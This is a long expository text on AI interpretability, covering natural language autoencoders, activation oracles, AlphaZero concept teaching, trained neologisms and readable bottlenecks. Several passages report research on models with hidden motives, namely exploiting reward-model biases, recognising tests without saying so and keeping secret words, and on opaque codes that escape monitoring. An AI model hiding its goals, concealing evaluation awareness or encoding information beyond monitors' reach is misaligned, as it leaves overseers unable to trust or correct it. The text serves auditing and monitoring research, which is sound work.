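These findings give some support to the view that reasoning depends on language, because Claude seems to rely mainly on concepts it can name when it combines facts in several steps or completes an analogy. But a direction associated with "spider" is not a sentence, and none of these experiments shows that Claude combines such directions with anything like "if" or "because", so they are not evidence that it reasons in a language.

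The result may also be peculiar to language models. The Anthropic team points out that a language model can act only by producing word-pieces, so keeping intermediate results in a form close to words is convenient. People also act with their bodies, and their workspace includes images and intended movements. The team predicts that language models that also generate pictures may develop a visual part of the workspace. If that is right, Claude reasons with words because it produces words. This would be compatible with the evidence from aphasia that adults can reason after losing most of their language.

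Some evidence also supports the view that much understanding is wordless. Over 90 per cent of the variance in Claude's activations lies outside the J-space, and Claude can write fluent Spanish or keep its lines to the right length without using the corresponding words. The team used a sparse autoencoder to examine what lies outside the J-space and found mostly features for syntax and bookkeeping. This partly explains what is there, but not why it includes most of the vector for a concept such as France.

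The nameable part often contains the steps that lead to an answer, which is the most useful finding for people who want explanations from a model. If a language model refused an applicant a loan because her documents showed an irregular income, the lens might well show "income" and "irregular" before the model answered. But the team warns that a behaviour might run without the J-space if training has reinforced it enough, as line-breaking does. A model that has assessed millions of loans in training may make the decision this way, and its reasons would then be in the part of the activation that the lens can't read.

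## Translating a model's internal numbers into written descriptions

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in several sentences instead of listing single words as the Jacobian lens does. The sentences are easy to read, but they may not be faithful to what produced the model's behaviour.

### From an activation to words and back

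Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so researchers have no correct answers to train on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues get around this by training two copies of the language model to work together:

1. They put an activation into the first copy's prompt, in the place where the numbers for a word would normally go. This copy, the verbalizer, writes four or five short passages about it.
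2. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads the passages without seeing the activation and produces a list of numbers.
3. The researchers measure how far this list is from the original activation. They adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to small errors.

Training tries to make the average squared error as small as possible:

L = average of ‖h − r(z)‖²

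Here h is the activation, z is the description and r(z) is the rebuilt activation. The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average of ‖h − m‖²)

Here, m is the average of all the activations. A reconstructor that always outputs m, whatever the description, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Suppose there are only two texts, and each activation has two numbers. The average activation is then (3, 2).

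| Text | Activation | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | (5, 1) | (4, 1) | 1 | 5 |
| Contract | (1, 3) | (2, 2) | 2 | 5 |

The average error is 1.5 and the average distance is 5, so the score is 1 − 1.5 ÷ 5 = 0.7.

An ordinary language model hasn't been trained to read activations in place of words, and it writes nonsense when given one. The team therefore began with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. The team then trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. After the warm start the score was about 0.3 to 0.4, and training on the rebuilding error raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

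The formula for L does not require readable text. In early runs without a warm start, some descriptions turned into gibberish while the score went up. The warm start and a penalty for drifting from its style keep the descriptions in ordinary English.

### Evidence that the descriptions mean something

Even readable English could be a code that only the reconstructor can decode. To test this, the team shuffled the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

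The team also tested whether editing a description could change what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 tends to follow the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one that ends in "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. In that description, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation. About half the time, Claude then wrote a second line ending in "mouse" or "house".

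Another experiment provides evidence against the possibility that the edit worked just by making Claude more likely to write "mouse". The team asked Claude for a random odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude nearly always gave an even number. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activation to match, Claude gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit didn't involve any particular number. The result is fragile, since Claude's answers depended on small details of the prompt and the team could not reproduce the set-up on the public version of the model.

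Descriptions have also led researchers to facts they could check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. This made the team suspect the training data, where they then found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models. Without seeing the training data, an AI auditor that could read the written descriptions uncovered the model's hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Auditors with other interpretability tools succeeded in less than 3 per cent.

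In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested descriptions against recorded facts. They asked the open model Qwen3-8B to guess the native language of people who had written essays in English. The model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays. The same was true when it guessed the ages of bloggers and the periods in which old books were written, under almost every wording of the questions. The descriptions apparently brought out information that the model had picked up but could not report when asked directly.

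### Invented details

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a test text that gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description of the activation was correctly about a man's real name, but it wrongly gave that name as Kristopher Ellis, then his last name as Scott Gellell, and then his full name as Tracy Ellzell.

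Such errors are common. Lek and colleagues used a language model to check descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the descriptions' claims either contradicted the text or had no support in it. The descriptions were still informative, because a model given only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

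A claim can be true of the model even when nothing in the text supports it. The early descriptions that mentioned Russian would have failed this check, since nothing in the prompt was in Russian, but they correctly described what Claude was representing. This doesn't excuse the mention of Kristopher Ellis, or the many descriptions that quote sentences the text doesn't contain.

Broad claims in the descriptions are more reliable than specific ones. For Opus 4.6, roughly 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 24 per cent of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words. They therefore advise people to look for repeated themes rather than rely on any single claim.

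More training does not stop the descriptions from making false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of these claims stayed about the same throughout training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and bad writing increased as the reconstruction score rose.

They also cite a replication on Qwen2.5-7B that tested how much the warm start matters. Claude provided its usual guesses for one autoencoder and deliberately false ones for another, such as that a Latin American textile craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers then trained both autoencoders on the rebuilding error as usual.

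| Warm start | Final reconstruction score | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False guesses | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two scores are almost the same, although one autoencoder's claims were about ten times as likely to be plausible as the other's. In another run, the researchers had Claude end every guess with a remark that Carthage must be destroyed. The remark disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. Training on the rebuilding error therefore removes sentences that don't help with reconstruction, but it can keep false claims if they help.

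### Why a false description can score well

A false sentence can still give the reconstructor useful information. "Kristopher Ellis" is the wrong name, but it indicates that the text has just introduced a man's full name, and the activation may contain little more. If the verbalizer tends to name the wrong king from the right dynasty, the reconstructor can learn to treat any of those kings as a sign of the dynasty. The deliberately false guesses in the replication were also partly true, since they nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly.

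Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the score depends on individual claims by changing one claim at a time in descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations and checking whether the score fell. The test detected a clear fall for only about 2 per cent of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because in a control experiment a related test often missed topics that the activation did contain. But the score held up under paraphrasing and fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends mostly on the general subject.

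Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared how well descriptions distinguish one activation from another with how well they distinguish a true account of an activation from a false one. Denamganaï scored each description by how closely the reconstructor could rebuild the real activation from it. An activation's own description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat versions of itself with one claim changed only 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

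In one of these conversations, the user asked about trademark compliance, and the altered description had "copyright" instead of "trademark". Changes like this one moved the rebuilt activation an average of about 0.06 degrees further from the real one, while light paraphrases that kept every claim moved it 1.78 degrees further. The reconstructor was therefore more sensitive to rewording than to a change from true to false.

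Denamganaï assumes that the original description is true. But many claims in these descriptions are false, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims, and the judge would have had no basis for preferring the original. The 60 per cent figure may therefore understate what the reconstructor can do. It is harder to explain in this way why changing a claim had a much smaller effect than rewording it.

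Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests only whether a description picks out the right activation. They imagine a description that makes two claims. The first is that the activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the activation is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, replacing the second with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class need not lower the reconstruction score.

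People can succeed in the same way with a false description. If everyone in a village calls a building "the admiral's house", a courier will deliver parcels to the right door even if the owner has never been to sea. Successful deliveries are evidence that the phrase identifies the house, but not that an admiral lives there.

A verbalizer and reconstructor can also develop a private code, in which a false phrase stands for something else. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on small artificial models, where the content of every activation was known. To detect them, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had not been trained on that verbalizer's descriptions. The new reconstructor still used the true claims but mostly ignored the coded ones. The paraphrase tests suggest that the large autoencoders rely much less on such codes.

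### Attempts to make descriptions more truthful

The simplest fix is to reward true claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing had a language model check descriptions against the text, and rewarded the verbalizer for true claims and penalised it for false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged, because vague claims are rarely false. Doing it only for the last 50 steps made the checkable claims much more accurate without that problem. The method can't check claims about what the model being described is planning, because the text doesn't contain the answer.

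Lek and colleagues changed how the reconstructor is scored. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the reconstructor must answer with a vector of length 1. If it always answers (1, 0), its squared errors are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which average 2. A description that correctly rules out the last two possibilities leaves errors of 0 and 4, which also average 2, so the verbalizer gets no reward for that information.

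In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a blurred copy of the activation and has to sharpen it. If the blurred copy could have come from either (1, 0) or (0, 1), the same description lets the reconstructor determine which, so the verbalizer earns a reward. The new descriptions were about as informative as the old ones and contained fewer unsupported claims.

| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard training | Same, with Flow-NLA |
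|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81% | 73% |

This is a real improvement, but most of the claims still fail the check.

Dingeto argues that researchers should change the model instead of the autoencoder. The proposed method, RECAP, adds small linear readers to the model during training. Each reader is trained to recover chosen content from the activations, such as whether a certain word occurred recently, and the model's weights change to make this possible. Afterwards, an auditor can train a new probe to read the same content and compare the result with the description.

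Descriptions of the chosen content became almost perfectly accurate on the artificial models. On Pythia-160M, a small real language model, 44 per cent of the words attributed to the text in the descriptions actually appeared in it, compared with 6 per cent for a version trained without the readers. Keeping 64 words readable had no clear effect on how well the model predicted text.

The fresh probes were more reliable than the descriptions. Dingeto tested them against an adversary that replaced a true word in a description with the false word that gave the best reconstruction score. Choosing the word this way reduced the score's usual penalty for a false word by about 87 per cent. A probe on the RECAP model still ranked true words above false ones 95 per cent of the time, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

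Developers have to apply RECAP during training, and it works only for content they choose beforehand. A bank could use it to keep "irregular income" readable, but not a concept like direction 4,017, because nobody could label the training examples. RECAP also ensures that the model stores the content but doesn't ensure that the model uses it. In Dingeto's experiments, changing the stored content hardly affected what the model did.

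### Asking questions about an activation

An auditor who wants to know whether a model thinks it is being tested may have to read many descriptions before finding one that mentions it. The auditor can instead put the question directly to an activation oracle, a method developed by Karvonen and colleagues. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the usual design, in which researchers further train a copy of the model to answer questions about activations that they insert into its prompt. They can use activations whose content they already know, such as those from a model just instructed to talk about quantum mechanics.

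*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle on a model built to recognise tests without mentioning them. The researchers ask the oracle whether the model believes it is in "evaluation" or "deployment", and also ask with the two words swapped in case the oracle favours whichever comes last.

A question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one oracle about an activation from a conversation about bypassing electronic locks, its answer was an invented explanation about making brand names memorable. Rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by about 10 per cent. The researchers give more weight to an unprompted mention of Russian in a description than to an oracle's "yes" to a question about Russian.

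It is also hard to tell how certain an oracle's answer is. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that the answers are plain sentences with no sign of certainty, and cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. One remedy is to ask the same question several times and keep an answer only if most of the responses agree. That removes random errors, but not errors the oracle makes every time. Even a consistent "no" may be wrong, because an oracle can fail to report a concept that is present in the activation.

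Correct answers can be misleading too. An oracle may recover the text the model was reading and work out the answer from that, as a person reading the text could. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues note in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. Their changes to the training made oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the task into two steps. The system first writes out the text it recovers from an activation, and a different model then answers questions from that text alone, so an auditor can see where a mistake came from. On questions about short texts given to Llama-3.1-8B, the system scored 0.61 out of 1, compared with 0.42 for an activation oracle. It also invented fewer patient names in medical summaries. However, more than a quarter of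 the recovered texts were very repetitive, and the system recovers only the model's input, not what the model inferred from it.

### Testing a description when nobody knows the truth

Researchers have no record of whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether descriptions of its internal numbers changed when that belief ought to change. According to Anthropic, the descriptions indicated that Claude recognised a test on 26 per cent of problems from a well-known coding benchmark, but in under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. Making test questions more realistic also tended to lower the rate.

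Šekrst and Geld object that an activation that registered only how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way. They are right that these results fit both explanations. Researchers could tell the two apart by giving the model natural-looking tests that are truthfully labeled as tests, and real requests that look like exam questions. If the descriptions correctly report whether the model believes it is being tested, they should mention testing in the first case but not in the second.

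Šekrst and Geld also suggest testing individual claims by editing one clause in a description and running both versions through the reconstructor. If the rebuilt activation doesn't change, the score doesn't support the clause. If it does change, researchers can add the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's activation, as in the rabbit experiment, and see whether the model behaves as the edited clause implies.

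One successful edit would not be enough to confirm a description, because the added numbers might act like a new instruction instead of altering a belief the model already had. Suppose a description attributes a refused loan to irregular income. If it is right, changing "irregular" to "regular" should reverse the decision and lower the interest rate the model offers, but make no difference to applicants it refused for other reasons. Editing a rival description that blames untidy documents should change neither the decision nor the interest rate. The more of these predictions turn out right, the harder it is to explain the results without accepting that irregular income led to the refusal.

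The descriptions should also help people predict things they couldn't predict from the conversation alone. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which Karvonen and colleagues tested whether several methods of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, helped predict when a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the methods did better than reading the transcript. Denamganaï points out that a tool used alongside the transcript can help only with questions the transcript doesn't settle, so a fair test has to use such questions.

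An experiment could compare three groups of people who predict how a model will respond to altered prompts. The first group would see only the transcript, the second would also see the description, and the third would see the description with its main claim replaced by a plausible false one. If the second group did better than the first but no better than the third, the description would be helping only by conveying the general subject. If the second group clearly did better than both of the others, that would be good evidence that the main claim is faithful.

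Researchers should first try any such test of faithfulness on models in which they have planted something they can check for. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) worked with models trained to keep a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and had a verbalizer describe the difference, which revealed the word for most of the models. If a test is usually right about planted secrets, people have some reason to trust it on other models, though a motive that arises by itself in training may take a different form from one that researchers planted.

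Even a description that passed every test could omit something important. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that a model may hold some information in a form it cannot put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour. A verbalizer that learned to write from English summaries might never mention direction 4,017, even if many loans depended on it.

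## Whether people can learn concepts that only a machine has

People may be able to learn a machine's concept from examples, as children learn "red", even when nobody can describe it in words. Researchers have tried this in chess, where the best programs have long played better than any person.

### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched it for concepts that people lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all of whom have won world titles.

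AlphaZero has a neural network that suggests moves and a search procedure that works out how the game might continue. The researchers began with positions in which two versions from late in its training chose different moves, since these positions were likely to involve something the program had learned late. In each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. Assuming that some concept explained the preference, they looked for a vector v for which

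v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every move. Here z⁺ is the activation for a position in the preferred line, and z⁻ is the activation at the same point in a rejected line. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. (If AlphaZero's plan was to avoid something, the inequality points the other way.) Many vectors can satisfy this condition, so the researchers took the one whose numbers add up to the smallest total, ignoring minus signs.

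Suppose activations have three numbers and the lines are two moves long.

| | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 2) | (2, −1, 0) |
| After two moves | (4, 0, 1) | (2, 1, 3) | (2, −1, −2) |

A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition, so suppose the preferred line must score at least 1 higher each time. Both (0, −1, 0) and (½, 0, 0) meet this requirement, but (½, 0, 0) has the smaller total, ignoring signs. The concept vector therefore uses only the first number.

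Many of the vectors found this way represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position. To remove the useless ones, Schut and colleagues tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions involving it. They trained this version to imitate the finished program on some of these positions, then tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

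They then tested the remaining concepts for novelty, using the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its vector more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 18 of every thousand candidates. A concept that passes this test probably matters less in the positions people reach, but a grandmaster could still know it even if it seldom comes up in human games.

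### What the grandmasters learned

Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and some of its calculations. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
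| 1 | 12 | 0 (0%) | 5 (42%) |
| 2 | 12 | 4 (33%) | 7 (58%) |
| 3 | 12 | 3 (25%) | 5 (42%) |
| 4 | 16 | 6 (38%) | 7 (44%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, so that Black would push a pawn to drive it away, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king, so several moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would lose. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

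The researchers acknowledge that provoking a pawn move is an old trick, but suggest that using it to prepare such a sacrifice is new. If so, AlphaZero's concept is a new combination of ideas people already had, and a chess player can follow a description of it in ordinary words.

Another concept involved gaining space instead of winning back lost material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle afterwards, because Black could try to hold on to the extra material. The grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, so the scores may understate what they learned.

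Together, the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. Luck would rarely produce such a large gain, but the new puzzles may have been easier, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The study had no control group of players who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the grandmasters might have learned only that AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do, which would help with many puzzles. The results are fair evidence that experts can learn to predict AlphaZero better from a few examples, but weaker evidence that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts the researchers had found.

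### Whether the lesson needed words

The grandmasters received no definitions or names for the concepts. Schut and colleagues say that using puzzles let them avoid needing a language shared by people and machines. This supports the view that people can learn a concept without hearing it described.

But the lesson did depend on symbols. The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's calculations in chess notation, which they read fluently, and commented on them in the vocabulary of chess. One wrote that the advanced pawn would serve as a "hook" for White's own pawns. The researchers chose such strong players partly because the concepts were likely to be just beyond what they knew. A beginner who saw the same puzzles would probably learn very little.

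People can also learn different ideas from the same examples. Wittgenstein's pupil continued the "add 2" series correctly up to 1,000 while following a different rule, and two grandmasters could solve the same puzzles for different reasons. If the grandmasters put their ideas into words, they could find out where they disagreed.

Nobody has tested whether the grandmasters could pass the concepts on. Researchers could ask each grandmaster to teach some strong players with puzzles alone and others with puzzles and a spoken explanation, while a control group studied random positions. If the players who heard an explanation did best on new puzzles, the explanation would have taught them something the puzzles alone did not.

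### Training a model on one new word

Hewitt and colleagues argue for coining new words partly because a name might make a concept easier to pass on. They tested the idea on Gemma, an open language model from Google. They added a word to its vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding, so the model's behaviour doesn't change unless someone uses the word.

The training looks for the embedding E that makes this quantity as small as possible:

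average of L(x, y₁, y₂)

Here x is a prompt containing the new word, y₁ is an answer that fits the intended meaning, and y₂ is one that doesn't. The loss L is smaller when the model is more likely to give y₁ and less likely to give y₂. The new word therefore comes to mean whatever best accounts for the difference between the two kinds of answer.

One new word was about the length of answers. When the researchers asked Gemma to "ensure" that an answer had 400 to 600 words, or 600 to 1,000, it never did so on their test questions. With the new word in place of "ensure", many more answers had the right length.

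Another word was meant to make answers more varied. The researchers tested it with a game in which a model has to guess a number from 1 to 9. A random guess is wrong 8 times out of 9, so the chance that at least one of ten random guesses is right is

1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.31 = 0.69

or 69 per cent. After 40 guesses it is over 99 per cent. Without the new word, Gemma had only about a 20 per cent chance after 100 guesses, because it nearly always said 5 or 7. If it never said anything else, it could win only when the answer was one of those two numbers, which happens 2 times out of 9, or 22 per cent of the time. The new word made its guesses much more varied and greatly improved its chances.

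In both experiments, people taught the model a concept they already had. A third experiment instead tried to capture Gemma's own standard for a good answer. Gemma wrote and graded several answers to each question, and the researchers trained a new word on the highest-graded and lowest-graded ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma graded them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for answers that were "extremely not" good. The difference is small, partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4.

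People can learn more from the answers themselves. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. Asked for one that was extremely not good, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. The answers it graded lowest were often refusals. Someone who reads enough of these answers can learn something about Gemma's standards, but they could learn the same thing without the new word by reading answers alongside Gemma's grades. The word's main advantage is that people can combine it with other words, as with "extremely" and "not" here.

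### Asking the model what the word means

A word trained this way is a list of numbers, so people who read it in a prompt don't know what it means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) found in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* that people can sometimes learn the meaning by questioning the model. Using a small version of Gemma, they trained new words on seven kinds of answers, such as flattering or incorrect ones. They then asked the model for synonyms of each word and gave it a questionnaire about the word's meaning. A stronger model turned the questionnaire replies into a longer description.

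To test a synonym or description, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured how far the model's answers moved towards the training examples:

score = (x − b) ÷ (t − b)

In this formula, b is the model's usual result, t is the result for the training examples, and x is the result with the wording being tested. For example, Gemma's answers usually averaged 42.9 sentences, while the training examples for the "single sentence" word averaged 1.2. A synonym that brought Gemma's average down to 22 would score (22 − 42.9) ÷ (1.2 − 42.9), or about 50 per cent.

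| Kind of answer | New word | Longer description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Incorrect | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The longer descriptions usually worked nearly as well as the new words, although nobody had trained the model to describe the words. The main failure was the word for frequent use of "like", which the model said was a synonym of "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The researchers had started that word's training from the embedding of "single", so the model was probably describing the starting point instead of what the word had come to mean in training. The synonyms for the "incorrect" word, which also started from "single", were "small",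 "tiny", "little" and "mini".

A high score doesn't guarantee a true description either. The researchers had trained the "incorrect" word on wrong answers, but its description was an instruction to reply with random words or characters, or to refuse to engage. Such replies also count as incorrect, so the description could score 127 per cent without matching what the word meant to the model. Natural language autoencoders have a similar weakness because a false description can still lead to a good reconstruction.

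In an earlier, informal experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word trained on single-sentence answers. Although this looked like a mistake, asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also shortened the median answer from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They are a reason to be cautious about any explanation a model gives in English, because a familiar word may affect models in ways people would not expect.

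The researchers also trained a word on a concept that is harder to explain: answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time with the new word and 28 per cent of the time when the prompt contained five examples instead. This shows that a model can learn the concept from a trained word, but the experiment did not test whether people could.

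People could already describe most of these concepts, which made it possible to judge the model's descriptions. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a post about the research, Hewitt says that nobody yet knows when a model will be able to describe what it has learned. The bank's engineers could try the method on direction 4,017 if their network were a language model. They would train a word on pairs of answers with high and low readings along that direction, and ask the model what the word meant. They would then need to check whether the description helped people predict the readings for new applicants.

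### A five-page proof

In December 2026, an AI model's solution to a famous mathematical problem showed how much ordinary language can convey. The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules for transforming lists of numbers. For example, the rule that turns (x, y) into (2x, 3y) keeps every point of the horizontal axis on that axis, so the axis is called an invariant subspace. With complex numbers, every linear operator in two or more dimensions has an invariant subspace of this kind, as long as the number of dimensions is finite.

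This is harder to establish in infinitely many dimensions. One operator shifts every number in an infinite list one place to the right and puts a 0 at the front. It keeps no single line in place, but it turns lists that begin with 0 into lists that begin with 0, so those lists form an invariant subspace. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had asked whether every bounded operator on ℓ² has an invariant subspace. ℓ² contains the infinite lists of numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum, and a bounded operator never stretches a list by more than some fixed factor. To count, the subspace has to contain its own limits, and it can't be just zero or the whole space.

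Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator without such a subspace. According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal research version of the model found the proof on 14 November. Anthropic researchers confirmed the argument and helped Claude improve the writing. The finished paper is only five pages.

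The paper builds the operator as a limit of simpler ones, which extend nilpotent operators on larger and larger finite spaces. A nilpotent operator gives zero if you apply it enough times. For example, repeatedly shifting (1, 2, 3) to the right gives (0, 1, 2), then (0, 0, 1), then (0, 0, 0). Small changes link copies of the same finite block. The paper then assumes that the limit has an invariant subspace and derives a contradiction.

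Antipov (2026) reports in the Russian news article *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that Claude took the general idea of building an operator out of blocks from a result OpenAI had published in October, but invented a different way for the blocks to interact. Mathematicians already had words for limits, blocks and nilpotent operators, so the solution, which people had failed to find for decades, needed no new vocabulary. This is good evidence that a superhuman result need not depend on concepts people can't express.

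People have also begun to explain the construction to one another. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) mentions that the mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a step-by-step account of what Badea calls the coupled-block construction. People can say what this name refers to, unlike the doctor and nurse who talk about "gloobish" patients without understanding what the word means.

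### Knowing a result and knowing how a machine found it

Other mathematical results from 2026 gave people much less understanding, at least at first. In July, a post of 216 characters disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which says that polynomial maps of a certain kind can always be reversed. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* (2026) explains that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and the model Claude Fable 5 found one that cannot be reversed. Anyone who knows enough algebra can check the example, but the formula alone doesn't explain why such a map exists.

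The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says, "Does that mean I understand it? Not yet." He had good reason to believe the theorem but still had to work out why it was true. The five-page paper on invariant subspaces shows readers directly why its result is true.

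Even a readable proof may not explain how it was found. The invariant subspace paper credits OpenAI, and Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that Claude read OpenAI's construction on 5 November, nine days before finding the proof. These accounts show where one idea came from, but they don't explain what made Claude think of linking the blocks by small changes. Human mathematicians also leave much of their thinking out of published proofs, as Thurston complained.

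Anthropic (2026) published more of the process behind an August result about the Riemann zeta function, including detailed transcripts and Claude's explanation of how it got there. Such records could help mathematicians learn to approach problems the same way. But Claude can work out intermediate steps in its activations without writing them down, so a transcript may omit something important, and Claude's later explanation may not accurately describe how it reached the result.

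Researchers could test what these records add by giving some mathematicians only the paper on a result and others the transcripts as well, then asking both groups to solve a related open problem. If those with the transcripts did better, they would have learned something about the model's approach that the paper did not convey.

A valid proof explains why a theorem is true, however anyone found it. An explanation of a loan decision also has to give the actual reason for the decision. A model could write five clear and correct pages showing that an applicant was a poor risk, even if it had refused her because of direction 4,017 in its internal activations. Those pages would not tell her why she was refused.

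## Building AI systems that reason in readable concepts, and what it costs

A rejected applicant could trust the bank's explanation more if the model had to use the stated reasons to reach its decision. Some researchers therefore build networks with a readable bottleneck, a stage through which all information must pass as words or named concepts. Such a network may perform worse because it has to discard any information that those words or concepts don't capture. If extra information still gets through, the words or concepts don't fully explain the answer.

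### Naming concepts before answering

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divided a network into two parts. The first part, g, turns an input x into a score for each concept on a list that people have drawn up. The second part, f, receives only those scores:

answer = f(g(x))

One of their tasks was to recognise 200 species of bird from photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. Suppose a smaller version has three concepts and two species. The photograph shows a shrike, but red berries behind the bird have misled the first part of the network.

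| Concept | Score | Weight for blackbird | Weight for shrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red on the wing | 0.9 | 3 | −2 |
| Black body | 0.2 | 2 | 0 |
| Hooked beak | 0.6 | −2 | 4 |

Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives 2.7 + 0.4 − 1.2 = 1.9 for the blackbird and −1.8 + 0 + 2.4 = 0.6 for the shrike, so the network outputs "blackbird". Someone who notices the berries can change the first score to 0. The totals become −0.8 and 2.4, and the output changes to "shrike".

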